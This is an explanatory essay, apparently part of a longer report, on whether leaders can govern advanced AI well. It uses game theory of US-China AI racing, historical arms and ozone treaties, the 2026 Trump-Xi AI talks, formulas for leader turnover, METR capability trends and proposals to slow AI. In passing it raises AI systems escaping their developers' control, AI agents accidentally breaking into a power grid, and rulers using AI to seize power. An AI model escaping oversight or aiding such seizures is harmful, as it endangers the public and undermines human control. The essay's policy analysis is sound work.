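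The choice also depends on how likely a bad ruler is. Suppose that ten companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 9.6%. Suppose that a single government project would cut the chance of an accident or theft to 2%, but that whoever controlled it might use it to seize permanent power. If both results are equally bad, the single project is safer only if the chance of such a seizure is below about 8%. (This generously assumes that no ruler could seize power with the companies' AI.)

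Central control is therefore more likely to go well in a country whose institutions reliably limit its rulers. Several bodies could each hold part of the authority over the project, so that no president could redirect it alone. But a project that guards its models against thieves will also tend to keep secrets from legislators, judges and the press, which makes it harder for them to notice if a ruler is abusing the project.

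## When several governments have to lead well at once

Good leadership in one country may not be enough, because a country that guards its own AI project well could still suffer from a careless project abroad. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could cross borders, and so could a disease designed with AI's help.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each government has a 70% chance of good leadership, independently of the others. The chance that two governments both have good leadership is then 49%, and the chance that three all do is 34%. For good leadership in every government to be more likely than not, each would need a chance of about 71% if there are two governments, and about 87% if there are five.

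Two governments are more likely to both be good if good conduct spreads, perhaps because one government's restraint strengthens moderates abroad. If a good government in one country raises the chance of a good one in the other to 90%, both are good 63% of the time. If only one of the two needs to be good, the chance of success is 91%.

Whether every government has to lead well or only one depends on the task. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low island where each family builds the stretch of sea wall in front of its own land. The lowest stretch decides whether the island floods, so every family has to build well. He contrasted this with several batteries firing at a missile headed for a city, where a single hit is enough. Keeping dangerous AI models from being released is more like building the sea wall. Inventing a reliable way to control AI is more like shooting down the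 missile, because one country can publish the method for the others, though they still have to use it.

### When two good leaders race anyway

Two good leaders can still fail to cooperate. Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to develop advanced AI carefully or to race. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 6. If either races, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets 0, unless the race causes a catastrophe, in which case both get −10. A government that races alone wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows one government's average payoff.

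| | Racing has a 10% risk of catastrophe | Racing has a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| Only this country races | 8 | 5 |
| Both race | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Only the other country races | −1 | −2.5 |

At a 10% risk, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the other is careful, and 3.5 instead of −1 if the other races. So both race and get 3.5, although both would get 6 if both were careful. This is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither confessed.

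At a 25% risk, each country does best by copying the other, which makes this an assurance game. Neither government wants to race, but each will if it expects the other to. With these numbers, a government does better by being careful only if it is more than about 79% sure the other will be careful too. Two leaders who are each 70% sure the other will be careful will therefore both race.

In an assurance game, good leaders can succeed by giving each other reasons for confidence, such as inspections or advance notice of what they are doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, even complete confidence doesn't help, because a government that is certain the other will be careful still gains by racing. The leaders have to change the payoff from racing. At the 10% risk, a penalty that lowers a racing country's payoff by more than 2 turns the dilemma into an assurance game, and a penalty of more than 4.5 makes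 being careful the best choice whatever the other does.

The two columns differ only in the risk, and the game changes at 20%. Researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave estimates of AI risk both above and below that figure. The survey didn't ask about a race, but two honest and able leaders could read the answers and disagree about which game they are in. The value of winning matters too. If winning is worth 12 instead of 10, even the 25% column becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers and people in the industry think that the first company to master self-improving AI could get too far ahead for anybody to catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

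A leader who cared equally about both countries would have no reason to race in either column, because racing lowers the combined total. But voters choose leaders to look after their own country, and even an impartial leader might fear what a rival government would do if it won the race.

### The bomb in 1946

In 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it offered to give them up. A government committee under Dean Acheson had proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added that violators would be punished swiftly and that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would destroy its bombs only once the controls were working.

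Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed first and controls to follow. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Baruch's additions made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse, and Acheson had opposed them. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he was very unlikely to let foreign inspectors travel freely around his country. A more tactful American would probably have failed too. The institutions gave little help. The UN was less than a year old, no great power had ever accepted such inspections, and in August 1946 Congress banned the sharing of nuclear secrets even with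 Britain. The timing was also unlucky, because news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had broken in February 1946.

Each side wanted the other to go first. Governments can sometimes solve this by taking small matching steps, so that neither is badly exposed, but this is hard when one side has bombs and the other has none.

### Biological weapons in 1969

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking any other country to do the same. The United States would destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. Nixon's advisers had concluded that the country didn't need these weapons because it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, germs are hard to aim, and a cheap way to kill millions would mostly help poorer countries catch up. On this view, giving up biological weapons was the best choice whatever the Soviet Union did, so Nixon faced neither a prisoner's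 dilemma nor an assurance game.

Nixon deserves credit for ordering a full review and overruling military chiefs who wanted to keep the option of germ weapons. But he was not a model of enlightened leadership, and in private he spoke dismissively of the treaty that followed. Luck also helped. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah, probably from nerve gas, and the public outcry extended to germ weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who argued for giving them up, happened to know Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger from Harvard.

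The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons worldwide, but it was a weak institution because it provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

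Nixon's restraint therefore did little to improve Soviet behavior, because Soviet officials didn't believe in it and nobody could verify it. The United States lost little as a result, since its decision had never depended on Soviet honesty. A government that paused its AI development alone could be as relaxed about cheating by other countries only if falling behind did it little harm.

### The ozone layer in 1987

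The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Community signed in September 1987, is the most successful of the three. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and destroy the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. Every member of the UN has since joined, and countries have phased out nearly all the substances it covers.

President Reagan, who generally disliked regulation, approved a strong American position on cutting CFCs, although some in his administration opposed it. His interior secretary was widely reported to favour protecting people with hats and sunglasses instead. But Reagan had an easier choice than Truman, because the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit Americans far more than it cost, even if no other country took part.

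The protocol changed the payoffs for countries that were less keen. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which worked like the penalty in the table. From 1990, a fund also helped poorer members pay for substitutes. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the treaty worked because of the trade restrictions. Members also meet regularly to review the science, and can tighten existing limits without negotiating a new treaty.

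Luck helped here as well. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits because it expected to sell the substitutes. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, just as governments were preparing to negotiate. It also helps that scientists can detect cheating by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

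Three famous cases suggest that cooperation is much easier when the main countries would gain by acting alone, and that reluctant countries need a reason to join, though they can't show how often good leaders manage to cooperate. A few companies dominate advanced AI, as a few dominated CFCs, but the AI companies have no safe substitute to sell. Sampling the air can't reveal a secret AI project, although the largest projects need chips and data centres that are hard to hide.

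### Trump and Xi in 2026

President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China met three times between May and November 2026. *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi* (Guldogan, 2026) reports that after the first meeting, in Beijing, Trump said he had raised AI safeguards and that Xi saw the two countries as the only real competitors. Trump said this on May 21, the day he called off his order on AI testing.

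By September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were urging the American and Chinese governments to slow AI down together. Neither government welcomed the idea. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Trump's reply that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A Chinese spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering".

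At the summit in Washington on September 24–26, the US and China nevertheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the two governments' accounts were similar, except that China's foreign ministry wrote "AI" and the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence. The White House added that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term.

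Neither government explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer on each side. These details matter because the channel is most useful when the facts are uncertain. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need to convince Beijing within hours that it had not ordered an attack.

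On September 26, as Xi's visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he also said a country in the lead doesn't "open it up" to its rival. Three days later he said a joint venture would mean giving away secrets, according to MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI*.

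Trump was describing something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which the leading country gains by pressing on. Xi spoke at the White House as if the race were an assurance game. The Los Angeles Times reported him saying that competition should be a race in which each side catches up with the other, not a wrestling match. But those words didn't commit China to anything, and the country that is behind has more to gain from a slower race. Trump's confidence may also have helped. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that believing in an American lead made Trump more comfortable about allowing talks.

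The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced what he called a very important agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from the same interview. In one, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" may start without a human. The second version would allow an AI to make thousands of smaller decisions, including ones that start a war by accident. Bessent also didn't explain what "involved" means. It could describe an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by an AI, and who therefore has little control over the decision.

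The Chinese account was vaguer. Global Times (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it didn't mention a military agreement. Trump himself spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The declaration that he, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen has four points, none of which concerns AI (full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

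News outlets differed even on what Trump said in a public speech in Shenzhen. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing any "robust regulation" of AI, while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as saying "globalist regulation". He was ruling out strict rules of any kind if he said "robust", but may have objected only to international bodies if he said "globalist".

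Still, the military agreement could be worth having if both governments mean it. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition, and for now he may be right, because neither army gains much by letting AI start a major operation alone. That could change if AI became so much faster than human officers that waiting for an officer to decide meant losing.

As of early December, the two presidents expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit. It is due on December 14 and 15 at Trump's golf resort near Miami, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). The main themes are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, according to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump*. Trade may draw attention away from AI, since a tariff truce expires on January 10.

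### "As long as you and I are in charge"

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China's foreign minister has likewise called meetings between the two heads of state the anchor of the relationship, according to a supplement in the Los Angeles Times, *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*.

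Personal trust is valuable in an assurance game. If getting to know each other makes two leaders 90% sure that the other will be careful, instead of 70%, they pass the 79% needed in the example, and being careful is worth the risk for both. Leaders can also act faster than treaty negotiators, who may take years.

But that confidence is specific to two people. If a new president takes over and confidence falls back to 70%, both countries start racing again, even if the new president is as good as the last one. Trump's term ends in January 2029 at the latest. At the turnover rates Berry and Fowler found in stable democracies and stable autocracies, an average pair of leaders, one from each, has only about a 48% chance of both being in office two years later.

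The United States and China have already had one AI dialogue that depended on the leaders who agreed to it. Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden did so in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but did not meet again before Biden left office. In November 2024 the two leaders also agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but set up no way to verify compliance.

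The hotline between Washington and Moscow lasted longer. After the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments signed a memorandum in June 1963 that specified the cable route, a back-up radio link and the equipment at each end. They agreed to send written messages, which are harder to misunderstand than speech. When war broke out in the Middle East in June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to make sure that neither misread the other's moves. By then John F. Kennedy, who had set up the hotline with Nikita Khrushchev, was dead, and Khrushchev had lost power.

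A working hotline between governments doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Formal treaties can fail too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, as Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* notes. The Biological Weapons Convention has outlasted everyone who negotiated it, but one of its main sponsors violated it for about the first twenty years.

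An agreement that outlasts the leaders who made it must therefore also give later leaders a reason to comply, including those who dislike it or lead badly. The Montreal Protocol does this, because a country that left would face trade restrictions and scientists would notice its emissions. The AI agreements of 2026 have nothing similar so far. The incident channel would be the easiest to strengthen. Both governments could write down which events require a message and how quickly the other side must answer, and give the job to permanent staff who would remain after both presidents had left. The rule about humans in military decisions is much harder to secure, because an inspector examining a weapon could not easily tell whether a person or a program had given the order to fire.

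## What would make good leadership more likely than not

No country can count on having good leaders for long, so countries need agreements that survive a change of leader. How much of the time a country has good leaders depends on how easily it recovers from a bad one and how easily it loses a good one.

### Recovering from bad leaders and keeping good ones

The invented successions used earlier follow a general formula. Let *g* be the chance that a bad leader gives way to a good one at the end of a term, and *b* the chance that a good leader gives way to a bad one. A leader who wins another term counts as staying the same. In the long run, the share of terms with a good leader settles at the level where the two kinds of change balance. If that share is *s*, then *sb* = (1 − *s*)*g*, which gives

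*s* = *g*/(*g* + *b*).

The share is above one half only if *g* is greater than *b*. Nobody has measured *g* or *b* for any country, so any numbers put into the formula are only illustrations.

With *g* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3, a country has a good leader 62.5% of the time, but the chance of three good terms in a row is only about 31% (0.625 × 0.7 × 0.7). Such a country will probably have a good leader when it makes one particular decision, but probably not throughout all twelve years.

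If we divide both numbers by ten, so that *g* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.03, leaders are still good 62.5% of the time, but good and bad periods both last much longer. The chance of three good terms in a row rises to 59%, and the chance of three bad ones rises from 9% to 34%. The slow-changing country is safer than the fast-changing one if a single bad term could cause lock-in, but less safe if lasting harm takes several bad terms in a row.

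A country can have mostly good leaders even if most newcomers are bad, as long as voters keep the good ones longer. Suppose only 40% of newcomers are good, but voters give a good leader another term 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. Then *g* is 0.28 (0.7 × 0.4) and *b* is 0.18 (0.3 × 0.6), so leaders are good 61% of the time. *Replacement and Reputation* (2025) proves a stronger result in a model where politicians may stay in office indefinitely. If some candidates are good, voters who keep replacing disappointing incumbents eventually remove every bad or merely opportunistic one. This can take a long time, though. With *g* = 0.28 and four-year terms, a country with a bad leader waits about 14 years on average for a good one.

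In the same example, barring anyone from serving more than two terms lowers the share of good leadership from 61% to 47%, because voters have to give up good leaders they would have kept. But if bad leaders can rig elections and so win another term 90% of the time, leaders are good 18% of the time without the limit and 37% with it. Term limits therefore protect against leaders who rig elections, but in a country with honest elections they remove good leaders for little benefit.

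Bad leaders may also stay because they have a say in their own replacement. *Political Selection and Persistence of Bad Governments* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2010) analyses a model in which some members of the government can veto changes to its membership. A weak minister may know that an able newcomer would improve the government and still keep her out, because the new government might replace him next. Even a little of this power can preserve a very incompetent government. In the model, a dictatorship run like a monarchy may do better than one run by a junta, because a king whose own place is safe has less reason to fear able ministers.

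The model suggests that democracies' main advantage may be in adapting when conditions change, rather than in governing better when conditions are stable. "Flexibility is really where democracies excel," Egorov told Boerner, in *Which Form of Government Is Best?* Advanced AI would change conditions extremely, and leaders who were adequate before it arrived might not be adequate afterwards. The model is theoretical, so it shows how bad governments could persist but not how often they persist for this reason. It does show that vetoes differ in their effects, since a legislature's veto over policy limits a bad leader, while a leader's veto over his own replacement lowers *g*.

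A well-governed country should concentrate on keeping good leaders (lowering *b*), and a badly governed one on replacing bad leaders (raising *g*). With *g* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3, lowering *b* by 0.1 raises the share of good leadership to 71%, while raising *g* by 0.1 raises it only to 67%. In a country with *g* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, where leaders are good 29% of the time, raising *g* by 0.1 brings the share to 38%, while lowering *b* by 0.1 brings it only to 33%.

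### When limits buy more than better leaders

People want good leaders mainly for the sake of good results, and a bad leader sometimes gets those too. Let *p* be the chance of having a good leader when it matters, *a* the chance that things go well under a good leader, and *c* the chance that they go well under a bad one. The overall chance of a good outcome is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*.

Suppose *a* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.3. Raising *p* by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the chance of a good outcome, whatever *p* was before. Strengthening the limits on bad leaders enough to raise *c* by 0.1 adds 0.04 if *p* is 0.6 and 0.07 if *p* is 0.3. So limits help more where good leaders are rare. With these numbers, the two improvements are equally valuable when *p* is 0.5.

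A good outcome can be more likely than not even if good leadership isn't. With the same *a* and *c*, that is true whenever *p* is above 0.4. With a lower *a* of 0.6 and a *c* of 0.1, *p* would have to be above 0.8.

Limits such as vetoes also obstruct good leaders, which lowers *a*. A new limit that raises *c* by 0.1 and lowers *a* by 0.05 is worth having if *p* is below about 0.67. A country that is very confident in its leaders would do better without the limit, but countries are often wrong about their leaders, and the people most confident in a leader tend to be that leader's supporters.

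The formula describes one decisive period. If three successive terms all have to go well, the chance that they do is only about 25% with *g* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3.

### Thirteen doublings in one term

Both formulas use the term of office as their unit of time, and AI may change a great deal within a single term. The research group METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. If this growth continued for a four-year term, there would be about 13 doublings, and the time horizon would exceed a century of full-time work. President Trump's term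 has about 26 months left, enough for seven doublings, which would raise the time horizon from 27 hours to nearly two years of full-time work.

Several critics doubt that the trend means this much. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objected to an earlier version of the measure because a computer could score every task, few tasks had penalties for mistakes, and the human comparison group was small and unrepresentative. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on the ones that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful.

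Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that records of real work at OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons than the benchmark, and slower growth when agents have to succeed 80% of the time. He is right that the horizons are much shorter. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their time horizon in that work is apparently a few hours, not 27 hours.

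OpenAI's figures on the speed of progress are less reassuring. Agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could complete at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. Even if it only doubled every seven months, it would double nearly seven times in a four-year term, from about three hours to roughly two months of work.

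The pace may not stay constant either. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the conclusion.

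Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo as expecting an "intelligence explosion", a burst of AI improving AI, in 2027. Most people who worry about extreme risks think those risks are more likely a few years away, and many outside that group dispute the premises.

If Kokotajlo is right, American voters won't elect another president before the explosion starts. For the presidency, *p* would already be settled, and reformers could change only *a* and *c*. If the decisive years come in the 2030s, elections have time to matter, and perhaps slower reforms do too. The table sorts some reforms by rough guesses of how soon they could have an effect.

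| Reform | What it mainly changes | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and AI tools for officials | *a* | Months |
| Compulsory testing of AI models, or a temporary power to halt them | *a* and *c* | One or two years |
| Debates and polls before nominations | *g* and *b* | The next election |
| Higher pay for politicians | *g* and *b* | The next few elections |
| New constitutional limits on rulers | *c* and *g* | Several years to decades |
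| A legislative chamber for future generations | *c*, at some cost to *a* | Decades |

The first four could have some effect within a term or shortly after, though the measured effects of pay are modest. Even popular constitutional changes are slow. Congress proposed the two-term limit on American presidents in March 1947, and the states took until February 1951 to ratify it. At the pace METR measured, AI time horizons would double 13 times in that period. The amendment also exempted Truman, who was president when Congress proposed it.

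### Preparing people and agreements in advance

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Human deliberation wouldn't speed up to match. In the paper's example, if the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

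MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that making sure superintelligent AI is aligned is not enough, even if it could then solve such problems for us, because some problems will come before that AI does and some opportunities will have passed by the time it arrives. They include choosing who is in charge, since politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years and replacing them can take months or longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to help the more responsible leaders and hinder the less responsible ones now, which would raise *p* in companies as well as governments.

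Their most specific suggestion is that AI researchers should form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. The researchers would have to do this soon, because they will lose their bargaining power once AI can do their jobs. Protests by OpenAI's employees stopped a political donation in 2026, which is a little evidence that staff pressure works. But stopping a donation is much easier than stopping a model. A union would also have to agree on who is irresponsible, and both AI networks in the 2026 elections thought they were supporting the responsible candidates.

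Recruiting experts would raise *a*, because even a good leader may misread a safety test if nobody can explain it. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend higher salaries for specialists and hiring rules that don't reject skilled people for lacking a formal qualification. Hardly anybody opposes expertise in principle, and an agency can hire within months. But the best candidates often come from AI companies, may expect to go back, and earn several times what a government pays. There is also little direct evidence about what such hiring achieves, since studies of pay have mostly looked at politicians.

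The paper also recommends getting officials used to AI advice early. In 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the most powerful public models, and the paper proposes easing the procurement rules and training staff before a crisis. But better advice also makes bad leaders more capable. If it raises *a* from 0.8 to 0.85 and lowers *c* from 0.3 to 0.25, the chance of a good outcome rises by 0.01 when *p* is 0.6 and falls by 0.02 when *p* is 0.3.

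MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that developers will build AI advisers that challenge users and decline to help them seize power, even legally, but recognise that leaders may not listen. Another reason for caution is that current models are weak at tasks that need judgement, as most of a leader's hardest decisions do.

A better argument for acting early is that limits on power are easier to agree on before people know who will hold it. Almost every American would now agree that no small group should control the government, and nobody knows who would be in that group. Once some people can see that advanced AI will make them powerful, they will resist the limits. The same reasoning could apply between countries. Before either the United States or China has won a race to superintelligence, both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting wealth and power to a 20% chance of all of it. Afterwards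 the winner has no reason to share. Such a deal would raise *c*, because the loser would keep something even under a bad winner. But the winner might break the deal, and the paper concedes that making such commitments credible is very hard.

### What slowing down would buy

The remaining proposal in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is to slow the fastest phase of AI progress, so that leaders have longer to think. This would raise both *a* and *c*. The paper suggests three ways to do it. A leading country could build a big enough lead to slow down safely, although its rivals may think it is simply racing. Governments could require tests before release, which would probably need an international agreement to stop development moving to countries without them. Or developers could make some of the progress sooner. If they find the easy software improvements now, while chips are still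 scarce, AI systems will have fewer left to find later, and progress will speed up less suddenly.

Speeding up now to slow down later was already hard to argue for in 2025. It has become harder since METR's findings at Anthropic, because if AI is already speeding up AI research, more progress now could bring the dangerous phase closer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now favours slowing AI development by law. He proposes, among other measures, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. As first steps, Anthropic is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and trying out a 14-day waiting period. Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

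Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group led by Kokotajlo. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much time these measures would gain. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its research continues in the meantime. These are median results from a model with very uncertain inputs, and Lifland thinks the estimate for Anthropic's delay is slightly too low.

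Two months could be enough to finish a safety test or brief a new minister, but American presidential elections are four years apart. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

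Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful companies can make the risks very small. According to The Indian Express, Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it.

A delay that lasts past an election could also change who is in charge when the decisive moment comes. Suppose again that *a* = 0.8, *c* = 0.3, *g* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3. If a good leader is in office, the chance of a good outcome is 80% now and 65% after the election, because a bad leader may have taken over. If a bad leader is in office, the chance is 30% now and 55% after the election. Extra time for safety research could easily outweigh a loss of 15 points, but delay looks much better to people who distrust the present government.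 They may therefore disagree with its supporters about a long pause even if both sides have the same expectations of the technology.

### Institutions for people not yet born

Some reformers want to change what leaders of every kind pay attention to. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill (2020) argue that people in future centuries matter as much as people today but have almost no political representation. They trace short-sighted policy to ignorance about the future, lack of concern for it, and institutions that punish politicians for acting on such concern. They propose three reforms they think governments could begin at once, and a fourth for "the coming decades and centuries".

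The most practical proposal is a set of government research institutes that would choose their own subjects and report publicly on long-term trends. This would mainly raise *a* by giving leaders more accurate beliefs. The evidence comes from bodies such as the US Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 studies. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, and one analysis credited its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion. Congress still closed the office in 1995. John and MacAskill suggest letting professional associations choose the researchers and requiring the legislature to respond to reports, but neither safeguard would stop a legislature from cutting the institutes' budget.

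They also propose permanent "futures assemblies" of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who would serve for about two years on a legislator's salary and advise on behalf of future generations. Ignoring their advice would embarrass a government, so an assembly might slightly raise *c*. Ireland's citizens' assembly led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion, which shows that such bodies can have influence but not that they look far ahead. The Swiss assembly on AI made no proposal specifically about losing control of it.

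Their third immediate reform is a "posterity impact statement" for any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. A British bill of 2020, which never became law, would have made public bodies assess effects at least 25 years ahead. In a strict version, legislators would pay an insurance premium to cover the harm they expected a bill to do. This might discourage reckless laws, but nobody can calculate an accurate premium for a law on superintelligent AI. Statements can also take years to prepare. The White House Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that federal environmental impact statements had taken four and a half years on average, longer than a presidential term. Requiring a similar statement could delay an urgent AI safety law more than it restrained a careless government, since a government that does nothing doesn't have to write one.

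The long-term proposal is an upper house devoted to future generations, with a veto over all legislation. Its members would be citizens chosen by lot, perhaps with some experts, and their pensions would depend on how well their decisions turned out decades later. This could raise *c* a good deal by stopping laws that sacrifice the future. Like any extra veto, it would also block some good laws, and whoever chose the measures of success would have great influence over the house.

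John and MacAskill admit that such powerful bodies are probably too partisan to survive at present. Israel created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and didn't replace him when his term ended in 2006. Hungary's commissioner lasted as a separate office from 2008 to 2012. Wales has had one since 2016. The Welsh office may have lasted because it can only advise and review public bodies, not block their decisions. If a country created the upper house in 2030 and judged its members' decisions after thirty years, it would not know until 2060 whether it had rewarded the right people.
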